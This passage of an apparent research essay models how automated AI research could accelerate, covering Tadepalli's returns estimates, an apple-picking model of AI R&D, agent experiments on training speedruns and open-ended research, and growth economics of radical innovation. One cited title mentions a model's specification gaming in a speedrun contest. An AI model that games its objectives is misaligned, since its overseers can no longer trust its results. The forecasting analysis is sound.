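$$1 - \alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \nu = cA^{\eta}$$

A 1% rise in $A$ shrinks the human-only share of tasks by $\mu$% and raises efficiency by $\eta$%. The constant $c$ only sets the scale. With staff and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

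$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, measure how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability returns, $r_C$, measure the same for the limit in the last column of the table. In the long run, acceleration depends on the lower of the two. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves quickly, the number of automated researchers grows too slowly to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

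### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to measure AI capability, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Under this assumption, the lengths of METR's test tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software.

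| Quantity | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the input ranges are rough and the data describe past AI development. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together exactly.

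The estimate of efficiency growth averages four measurements that differ more than tenfold. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Used alone, it gives efficiency returns of 0.1. That value is probably too low even for fixed hardware, because the measurement leaves out the whole switch to Transformers, which also helped small models. Forethought's figure for constant compute, a 155-fold gain in eight years, includes the switch and gives returns of about 0.7, but neither value produces an explosion.

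The estimate of capability returns is less secure than it looks. The 60% figure comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. The best models can already do tasks near the top of this range, so the estimate now depends on tasks longer than any in the sample.

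Anthropic's largely automated share of work rose from 1% to 26% in five months. At that pace, the human share would halve in about a year, whereas Tadepalli's inputs imply about 100 days. As a rough estimate, the slower pace would lower the capability returns to about 1. However, a company may not yet use AI for everything it can do, so capability may be growing faster than these figures suggest.

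### Two quantities that move together

Tadepalli's model measures progress in both capability and efficiency, but both depend on a single quantity that changes over time, $A$, so neither can change without the other. With the baseline inputs, each halving of the human-only share comes with a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. A new paradigm could easily break this link. It might make many new tasks possible but run very inefficiently at first, as Greenblatt expects of early brain-like systems, or it might perform existing tasks much more efficiently without adding new ones.

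The exponents $\mu$ and $\eta$ are also constant, which rules out sudden shifts. Capability approaches 100% smoothly without reaching it. If present methods could never do the last tenth of research tasks, capability would stop at 90%, and no amount of AI labour would take the laboratory in the table past 370,000 researchers' worth of work. A new paradigm that removed this barrier would appear as a sudden fall in the human-only share or as a new value of $\mu$, and the equations allow neither. Tadepalli calls the constancy a particularly important assumption for capability. It allows past growth rates to be used to predict future ones, and a paradigm change would make those predictions doubtful.

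The formula for research output doesn't depend on this assumption, so a modeller could keep the formula and let capability and efficiency change separately. The modified model would show, for example, that a design with much wider abilities adds little to research if the laboratory has too few chips to run it on the new tasks. But the formula would still leave out one likely benefit of a new paradigm. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's model would represent this only as higher efficiency on that task, as if the laboratory had more copies of an ordinary researcher.

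### The apple-picking model

Tasks in Tadepalli's model need doing again and again, whereas a researcher can make a given discovery only once. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, build a model around this difference. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an AI agent can reach only those below a certain height. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with the growth law, their equation is

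$$\text{apples left} = q\,e^{-s_H x_H - s_A x_A} + (1-q)\,e^{-s_H x_H}$$

- $q$ is the share of apples that the agent can reach.
- $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on human and agent research.
- $s_H$ and $s_A$ are the rates at which people and agents find apples for a given amount of money.

The first term represents the low apples, which people and agents both pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick.

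Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples. For a million dollars, people find about a tenth of the apples that are left ($s_H = 0.1$), and agents search ten times as fast for the same money ($s_A = 1$). People work alone until the first agents arrive. The last three rows show alternative continuations from the second row.

| Spending | Apples left |
|---|---|
| 10 million dollars on people | 37% |
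| Then 2.6 million on agents | 16% |
| Then another 2.6 million on the same agents | 15% |
| Or 2.6 million on people instead | 13% |
| Or 2.4 million on new agents that can reach 80% | 8% |

The first $2.6 million spent on agents achieves as much as $8.1 million spent on people. By then the agents have made nearly all the easy discoveries, and the next dollar is better spent on people, who still find the same fraction of the remaining discoveries per dollar as before. The agents give the laboratory a one-time gain but don't speed up later human research. The next jump comes when a stronger generation of agents can make harder discoveries.

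The model needs two numbers to describe the state of research, the low apples left and the high apples left. Two laboratories could each have 16% of their apples left, one after using agents and the other after spending about 18 million dollars on people and nothing on agents. Agents could still pick up to 10 of those 16 percentage points in the second laboratory, but less than 2 in the first. A model with a single stock of progress would treat the two laboratories as identical.

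In a version for AI that improves itself, each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, and the total picked so far determines how high the next generation can reach. Agents can sustain this process without people only if $f \times b$ is above 1, where $f$ is the density of apples at the agents' current height and $b$ is the height gained per apple. A bare stretch of the tree stops the process, but people can help the agents past it, because apples that people pick higher up also increase the next generation's reach. Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept.

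They also expect total progress to look fairly smooth, because new models appear often and AI speeds up human researchers too. METR's estimate of a doubling in speed at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether AI is speeding up research in general or making a one-time set of easy gains with each new model generation.

A jump followed by a stall can have other causes. Cunningham and colleagues, in their paper on recursive self-improvement, consider an algorithm with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the compute, reducing one part's use to zero only halves the total. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with new architectures.

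### Agents that optimize AI training

Much of the evidence for one-time jumps comes from agents that tune small training runs. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, these sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and one kind only changed the random seed. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet novel research. Critics said the method was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically. Karpathy replied that the agent can write any code and learns from earlier experiments.

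Cunningham and Shetty also use the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Competitors credited AI systems with help on four recent improvements. Two saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations on the chip. Muon, an optimizer that human researchers developed during the contest, saved 21%.

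This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Muon arrived when a run still took half an hour, so there was much more time left to save. Agents have also made larger gains on narrower problems. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in an important piece of the code that trains Gemini, its main AI model.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent can replace about a week of professional human work before it can make no further progress, though elsewhere they put the figure at about a month. Both estimates rest on a loose reading of evidence from early 2026. Cunningham and Shetty stress that running the agent twice doesn't replace twice as much work.

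A later test fits the idea that stronger generations of agents have higher performance limits. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but the newer Claude Fable 5 did. One contest is not enough to tell how quickly these limits rise, however, and METR does not find the evidence that such limits exist overwhelming.

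### Agents with open-ended questions

These contests supply a goal and a score, which a search for a new paradigm would lack, so a study of open-ended research is more relevant. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about measuring and controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables has become unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional compute for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

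They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, surveying the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments without human help. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned these after small, weak tests and settled on less interesting ones. In one run, the agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then never changed direction, although it had more than a hundred hours left.

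Feedback didn't help much. The agents' own review process never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that human reviewers later identified. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, that agent used up its budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

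Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's then-strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have appeared since, but METR still found poor judgement in its November 2026 tests.

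Neither question required a new paradigm, so the study offers only indirect evidence about whether agents could find one. That evidence counts against their doing so soon, because searching for a replacement for neural networks would probably involve many more failed attempts and much less feedback than these agents had.

### A high apple or a different tree

The apple-picking model can most simply represent a new paradigm as an apple near the top of the tree, which only people can reach. But picking that apple would not move any of the others, and the model fixes the full set of apples from the start. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they ignore the new opportunities that human discoveries create for agents.

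Discoveries open up room for further improvement, even in the speedrun. In November 2024, competitors borrowed a way of connecting layers from a 2015 computer vision design, and later records kept building on it. A change of paradigm would open up much more room, because most of the easy improvements within the new paradigm would still be left to make.

In the numerical example, agents that can reach 60% of a new tree of the same size would pick 56% of its apples for $2.6 million. The same money bought them 20 percentage points on the old tree, where people had already picked most of the fruit. So agents that could never find a new paradigm might still exploit one very quickly once somebody else found it, and takeoff could then speed up sharply. But whether an apple is low depends on what the agent finds easy. Current agents have learned from a huge literature on neural networks, and they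 might reach less of a tree that nobody has written about.

Cunningham and Shetty call their model a simplification of search over a landscape. Researchers look for a design $x$ that minimizes a cost $f(x)$, without knowing the shape of $f$. On a bumpy landscape, they can't tell from a design's current cost how much better it could get. Two designs may perform equally well today even though one is nearly at its limit and the other has barely begun to improve.

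Apples correspond to the special case in which each part of a design contributes separately, so an improvement keeps its value whatever else changes. This is only roughly true within a paradigm, since Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to a Transformer overlapped. It describes a change between paradigms poorly, because much of the tuning for the old design would be useless for the new one. The new design may perform worse at first, and a search that accepts only immediate improvements would then reject it.

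Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at making small improvements to an existing approach and worse at finding a very different one. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared the AI tools of that time to machines that can jump higher than any person but are bad at making partial progress on a longer climb. The conjecture fits the open-ended study, in which agents refined weak projects for days without starting new ones.

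Agents might still find a new paradigm by accident. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from very little data and keep updating a model's weights during use, which might quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

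## Growth economics of radical innovation

Since at least 1990, economists have studied the choice between incremental innovation, which improves an existing line of technology, and radical innovation, which opens a new one. Their models include three things that takeoff models mostly lack: a reason for researchers to leave the old line, a cost of leaving it, and a rate at which new lines appear.

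### Refining old discoveries or looking for new ones

*Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) models research as a choice between refining past discoveries (intensive search) and looking for major new ones (extensive search). The model has two parameters, one describing the beliefs that guide researchers when they explore and the other the cost of making a new discovery relative to refining an old one. Together they determine how often major discoveries occur and how far researchers refine each one.

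Coding agents already make many small improvements cheaper. If they reduce the cost of major discoveries by less, Jovanovic and Rob's model suggests that a laboratory will shift its effort towards refinement.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik (2022), in *Radical and Incremental Innovation*, work out when a firm should switch. Each product belongs to a technology cluster, a family of related techniques. In the simplest version of the model, the $n$th incremental innovation in a cluster raises the product's quality by

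$$s_n = \eta\,\alpha^{n}\,\bar q$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average quality of technology in the economy, $\eta$ sets the size of the first step, and $\alpha$ is below 1, so each improvement is smaller than the last. A radical innovation opens a new cluster, where $n$ starts again from zero. Firms capable of radical innovation make incremental improvements until $n$ reaches a threshold, then try to open a new cluster.

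As a simplified example of the threshold, suppose the innovation that opens a cluster is worth 10% of average quality, and each later improvement is worth 80% of the one before. The later improvements add up to 40%, so a new cluster is worth 50% in total. Incremental research succeeds once a year, while an attempt at a radical innovation has a 5% chance of success each year, which gives it an expected value of 2.5% a year. The sixth improvement is worth 2.6% and the seventh only 2.1%, so a firm that compares these expected gains switches to radical research after six improvements.

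| Speed of research | Improvements before the switch | Time before the switch | Average wait for a new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 6 years | 20 years |
| Incremental research ten times as fast | 16 | 1.6 years | 20 years |
| Both kinds ten times as fast | 6 | 7 months | 2 years |

If only incremental research speeds up, the firm gets somewhat more out of the old cluster, 39% instead of 30%, and finishes with it much sooner. It then waits as long as before for a new one. Applied to AI, this would mean a burst of progress followed by a long stall. If both kinds of research speed up equally, the same history happens ten times faster. A takeoff model with a single speed-up for all research implicitly assumes that both kinds speed up equally.

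In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, firms that are open to disruption also sometimes make radical innovations by luck while working on incremental ones. A firm with a very productive technology gains more from each improvement to it, so it keeps refining that technology for longer before switching to radical innovation. The patent records of public companies give some support to this prediction. By the same logic, an AI company with large revenues from language models has more reason to stay with them than a start-up does.

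Incremental innovations arrive at a fixed rate in that model. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, let the rate depend on spending. Firms can improve their own products, which is internal innovation, or take over the products of other firms with something better, which is external innovation. A firm that spends $R$ on external research innovates at the rate

$$x = \left(\frac{R}{\chi\,\bar q}\right)^{1/\psi}$$

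The constant $\chi$ sets the scale. Because $\psi$ is above 1, doubling the spending less than doubles the rate. The exponent $1/\psi$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in the basic growth law. An external innovation has probability $\theta$ of being a major advance that starts a new wave of technology, so major advances arrive at rate $\theta x$.

Of the results from the economic models, this is the closest to something a takeoff modeller could use directly. Suppose $\psi$ is 2 and AI supplies 900 times as much research labour, as in Forethought's model. Major advances then arrive 30 times as often, and a field that used to change its paradigm every 30 years does so every year. But this assumes $\theta$ stays the same. If an innovation by an AI researcher is only a tenth as likely to be a major advance as one by a human researcher, the interval is ten years.

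Akcigit and Kerr fit the model to 23,927 American firms that obtained patents between 1982 and 1997. They attribute 20% of the growth from innovation to internal work by existing firms, 54% to external work by existing firms and 26% to new entrants. The 80% from external work and new entrants includes smaller improvements to technologies that other firms started, as well as breakthroughs.

### Opportunity that runs out and returns

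Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, treats technological opportunity as a resource that researchers can exhaust in the short run and renew in the long run. Ideas are points in a space with many dimensions, and a new idea is a mixture of existing ones. A mixture always lies somewhere between its ingredients, so mixing alone can never take researchers outside the region that their existing ideas span. Radical innovations and accidental discoveries supply new opportunity. If $B$ is the opportunity that remains,

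$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \text{opportunity opened by radical innovation} - \text{opportunity used up by incremental innovation}$$

In a takeoff model, $B$ would be the distance between today's software and the limit of the present paradigm.

An earlier working paper by Olsson explains that technology should advance in cycles because radical innovation is profitable only when incremental innovation has nearly exhausted existing opportunities and driven profits towards zero. Growth therefore slows before each breakthrough. If AI followed this pattern, a plateau would come before any change of paradigm, giving forecasters a warning.

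However, the cycle depends on researchers all doing the same kind of work and then switching together. With linear returns to each kind of research, everyone chooses the kind with the higher return. If returns diminish, it makes sense for a few researchers to look for radical innovations even while the old line is doing well. AI research looks more like this, since some academics and start-ups work on alternatives to today's designs while language models are still improving quickly. A new paradigm could therefore arrive without a plateau.

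*Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence* models incremental innovations, which raise productivity but use up opportunity, and radical innovations, which renew opportunity without raising productivity directly. Growth can continue at a steady rate only if the returns to radical innovation are at least as large as those to incremental innovation. Otherwise, a growing research workforce uses up opportunities faster than it creates them. A software explosion with an $r$ well above 1 could fail this condition, because $r$ is estimated mostly from improvements within deep learning.

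*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) also starts from combinations of old ideas but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. A thousand ideas can form about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand can form about 2 million. There are soon more possible combinations than anyone could examine, though perhaps only a tiny share are any good. The paper's main conclusion is that growth is limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by the supply of ideas.

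For AI, this is a version of the compute bottleneck, since automated researchers can propose far more designs than a laboratory can test.

The models also differ on whether combining known ideas can produce a new paradigm. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model it can, since radical innovations combine a firm's technology with its manager's knowledge and the general knowledge of the economy. In Olsson's model, combining ideas uses up the existing opportunity. If Patel is right that AI research mostly rewards connecting known ideas, then AI is well suited to finding a new paradigm in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but to exhausting the present one in Olsson's. Teng, an economist at Yale, similarly asks whether recombination in the economy as a whole crowds out fundamentally novel ideas or sustains progress.

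### The cost of rebuilding what surrounds a technology

A new technology is often of little use until other things change to fit it. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) studies general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. It defines them by three properties: many industries use them, they have much room for improvement, and improving them makes research in those industries more productive.

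Better motors make it worthwhile to redesign machines, and better machines increase the demand for motors. If the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, both innovate too little and too late. A new AI paradigm could face the same difficulty. Chip companies have little reason to design hardware for an unproven kind of AI, and without suitable hardware, researchers may be unable to prove that this kind of AI works.

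Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg model the resulting delay in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. Each new general-purpose technology leads firms to invest in complementary inputs, and it affects the economy only when enough of these are available. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall in the first phase, and growth picks up in the second. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg 1996) has industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of such cycles before sustained growth.

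Such a slump would be easy to add to a takeoff model. Suppose software efficiency normally improves by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. A laboratory then moves half of its researchers to a new design for a year, and progress falls to 0.25 OOMs. An outside observer would see only a slowdown during that year. If the new design then improves by 1 OOM a year, the laboratory is back on its old trend 18 months after the switch began and 0.25 OOMs ahead of it after two years.

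History suggests the delay can be long. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a "productivity pause" of some three decades before the surge that came with the electrification of American factories. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electrification (1894 to 1930, by their dating) and information technology (1971 onwards) than at other times.

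These delays are probably a poor guide to how long an AI laboratory would need. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machines that still worked, whereas a laboratory can rewrite its training software quickly, especially with AI programmers. New kinds of chips would take longer. The historical cases fit the later part of takeoff better, when businesses across the economy have to reorganise around AI. They concern how long people take to use a technology after its invention, so they do not help forecast the invention itself.

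### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world economic output with three modes of growth. Within each mode, output doubles at a constant rate.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
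| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold |

The date for industry looks odd. It comes from a formula that lets the old and new modes overlap, and output in recent decades has doubled only about every 15 years because the transition is still in progress. If $x$ is the contribution of the old mode and $y$ that of the new one, total output is

$$\left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$, the two contributions add up. When $a$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the economy switches quickly to whichever is larger. When $a$ is below 1, they complement each other, and the transition is slow. Hanson estimates an $a$ of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, he estimates 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming tools.

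The exponent determines how long a transition takes. If the two modes grow at rates $g_x$ and $g_y$, the economy's growth rate moves from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between them in

$$T = \frac{4.4}{a\,(g_y - g_x)}$$

This gives about 2,400 years for the transition to farming and 430 for the transition to industry. Each new mode has grown more than a hundred times as fast as the last, so Hanson expects output in a future mode to double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the transition would take about three years if the new mode complements the old, as industry did, and about six weeks if it replaces the old, as farming did.

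The exponent $a$ could also describe a change of paradigm in AI. If developers combine a new design with language models, as Greenblatt expects, $a$ would be low and progress would speed up gradually. If the new design makes language models unnecessary, as Byrnes expects, $a$ would be high and the change would be abrupt.

Hanson also considers two possible reasons why a faster growth mode did not start earlier. It may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology, or the chance of discovering it may rise with the size of the economy. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes further algorithms usable, which is similar to Hanson's first explanation but with compute in place of the economy.

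The forecast of a doubling time of a few weeks is much less certain than its narrow range suggests. It is based on only three earlier accelerations, including the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy. An alternative model, a sum of four exponential terms, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. Its forecasts for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years. Hanson gives a doubling time of days in a later version of the paper, and of a month or less in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*.

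Dates are even harder to forecast than speeds. When Hanson fitted the preferred model only to data up to 1900, the estimated doubling time for industry was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. But the transition date moved from 2020 to 2060, and the model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, whereas it grew 37-fold. A takeoff model with a change of paradigm would probably have the same weakness, because the date of the change matters a lot and past data provide little information about it.

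Growth may not have come in separate modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, by about 40 to 70% for each doubling. A study for Open Philanthropy likewise describes growth as faster than exponential on average over the long run. One contributor to the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* warns that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may be no better than informal debate. With such data, forecasters can claim historical support for either distinct modes or continuous acceleration.

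### Falling returns within fields

The best evidence that individual technologies run into diminishing returns comes from Bloom and colleagues, who define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity measured across a whole economy can mislead in either direction. It might hold steady because new technologies keep appearing, even as returns fall within each one, though Bloom and colleagues reject this possibility for the United States. It might also fall when no technology has become harder to improve. If an economy grows from 100 researchers working on 10 products to 1,000 working on 100, each product still has 10 researchers and improves as fast as before. The economy has ten times as many researchers but the same growth rate, so its measured research productivity falls to a tenth of what it was.

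To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity within individual fields and firms. In corn breeding, it fell by 6 to 10% a year between 1969 and 2009. Among American public companies, it fell by about 9% a year on average, and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5% of them. But by one measure it rose slightly for cotton, and in cancer research it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before falling sharply. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may become easier to find at first and harder later. If a new AI paradigm started with such a phase, the usual growth law, in which returns only fall, would be wrong during the period that matters most.

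They also estimate $\beta$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, with $\lambda$ set to 1. The returns to research are then $1/\beta$:

| Field | $\beta$ | Doublings of technology per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Public companies, by sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| United States economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, by the higher estimate | 7.2 | 0.14 |

The figure for chips matches the 5 doublings that Davidson uses for hardware. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the number of researchers grew so fast, not because returns diminish especially strongly there. The economy as a whole has much lower returns, even though it includes every new field that opened during the period. The comparison is rough, since doubling transistor density is a very different achievement from doubling national productivity, but it gives no sign that new fields remove diminishing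 returns.

In the 2017 version of their study, Bloom and colleagues leave open the possibility that the search for new products is as productive as ever. This could be so if all of the additional research went into improving existing products while the number of people looking for new ones stayed the same. They think this is unlikely, because no growth model explains why a growing population would allocate its researchers this way. It is more plausible in AI, where deep learning's success may have attracted nearly all of the field's new researchers, with little growth in the number looking for a replacement. If so, estimates of $r$ would reveal almost nothing about the returns to searching for a new paradigm.

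### Why stacked S-curves look exponential

A defender of smooth takeoff models can accept that every line of technology eventually stops improving and still expect a steady overall trend. A single technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. If new technologies keep arriving, their S-curves overlap and the total can rise steadily.

Suppose each new AI design improves software efficiency by 1 OOM over six years, with yearly gains of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 OOMs. A new design appears every two years, so eventually three designs are always in progress. In one year they add 0.05, 0.30 and 0.15 OOMs, and in the next they add 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05. The total is 0.5 OOMs every year, or about threefold, which is close to many estimates of recent software progress. Software efficiency therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic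 scale, even though the gains from each design rise and then fall.

The table shows what happens if this pattern holds for ten years and then either continues or changes. All figures are yearly gains in OOMs.

| Year | A new design every two years | No new designs after year 10 | The design of year 11 is worth 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
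| 13 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

The main defence of smooth models is that the trend already includes the effect of replacing old designs, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which designs will come next, or even that separate designs exist. This defence works well for the many small innovations within deep learning, such as new optimizers and better training data.

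Modeling innovation as steady progress works less well for changes of paradigm, because they are rare. If innovations arrive independently at an average rate of 100 per decade, the number in a given decade typically differs from the average by about 10%, so the total looks smooth. If they arrive at an average rate of one per decade, a given decade has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having two or more.

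A trend also includes changes of paradigm only if some occurred during the period it covers. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023, when deep learning was already the leading approach. Their trend therefore includes shifts from one kind of neural network to another, but no shift from neural networks to a different approach.

In the second column of the table, the supply of new designs stops, yet progress in the first year is only 10% below the trend. Existing estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to detect so small a shortfall. By the time the slowdown is obvious, in year 13, the field is two years late in finding a successor. A long, smooth record of progress is therefore compatible with both a sudden stop and the acceleration in the third column.

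Overlapping S-curves do not necessarily add up to a straight line on a log plot. If each new design adds one order of magnitude (OOM) and the interval between designs falls from two years to one, the yearly gain doubles from 0.5 to 1 OOM. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that all the relevant measures of performance have improved faster than exponentially over long enough periods. The growth rate can therefore change even when the combined trend of many technologies is smooth, and a forecaster who assumes a constant rate may be wrong even without a single dramatic breakthrough.

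### From the economy to an AI laboratory

Each of these designs could supply part of a takeoff model:

| Source | The old technology in AI | The switching cost | The arrival of a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanovic and Rob | Deep-learning methods that researchers can still refine | The higher cost of a major discovery | More frequent if discovery becomes relatively cheaper |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Neural networks, with each improvement smaller than the last | Improvements given up during the search | A chance each year, higher once improvements have become small |
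| Akcigit and Kerr | The current wave of deep learning | Spending on research outside a laboratory's own products | A fixed share of the results of that research |
| Olsson | The room left within neural networks | Profits from further refinement | Likely after that room has nearly run out |
| Weitzman | The stock of known methods | Compute for testing combinations | More frequent with more testing |
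| Helpman and Trajtenberg | Neural networks and the chips and software built for them | A slump while laboratories build replacements | Taken as given |
| Hanson | Growth at the present rate | A slow transition if old and new complement each other | More likely as the field grows |

The structures of these growth models transfer to AI much better than their numbers. Several of the models use patents to identify radical innovations, but even an exceptional patent can fall far short of a change of paradigm. One measure that Acemoglu and colleagues use counts patents in the top 1% by citations. More than half a million American patents are granted each year, so about 5,000 would qualify. One of their examples is a 1998 patent for an electrical surgical method, which other patents cited 50 times in five years, compared with a median of 3 for medical patents. It improved instruments in several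 branches of surgery but did not replace the basic design of surgery. A modeller who took an arrival rate from such data would greatly overestimate how often new AI paradigms arrive.

Other rates are assumptions. Akcigit and Kerr keep the share of major advances constant, and Hanson assumes that future accelerations will resemble past ones. These simplifications are reasonable for explaining how growth works, but they fix in advance how often the basic design changes, which is the most important question for a forecaster.

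Both patent-based models also contain a continuum of products. Individual breakthroughs are random, but the randomness averages out across so many products, so the economy grows at a constant rate. AI has one dominant paradigm, so the randomness doesn't average out. A takeoff model that borrowed the equations and used only the average arrival rate would spread a rare jump evenly over all years. To avoid this, the model would need to simulate the jump's arrival as a random event and produce a range of outcomes.

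The economic models also don't solve the problem of measuring a new design in the units of the old one. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a radical innovation replaces a product of quality $q$ with one of quality $q$ plus a fixed step. The new technology is better from the first day, by a known amount on the same scale, so the model leaves out poor early versions and abilities that the old technology could never reach. The slump in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model is a more realistic start, but they also measure the eventual gain in a single quantity, output.

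The largest difference from technologies such as electric motors and surgical instruments is that a new AI paradigm could itself become a better researcher, which would speed up the arrival of the next one. In most of these models, a new technology helps the next discovery by raising incomes or adding to knowledge, but people still make the discovery. Suppose the first change takes ten years on average and each change doubles the speed of the search. The average waits are then 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, so four changes take less than 19 years instead of 40. If new paradigms speed up only incremental research, the waits stay at 10 years and each paradigm runs out sooner. Patent data from the 1980s and 1990s cannot distinguish between these cases, because no technology of that period could take over the search.

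## Historical frequencies and expert judgement

Growth economics supplies equations for the arrival of new paradigms, but hardly any numbers that apply to AI. To fill this gap, some forecasters count how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends, and others use their judgement to correct a model's output.

### Counting jumps in other technologies

The most detailed count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty. They then looked for historical data on some natural measure of performance, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They dropped many suggestions because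 they couldn't find data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts a lead of more than ten years as a discontinuity and a lead of more than a hundred as a large one. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure.

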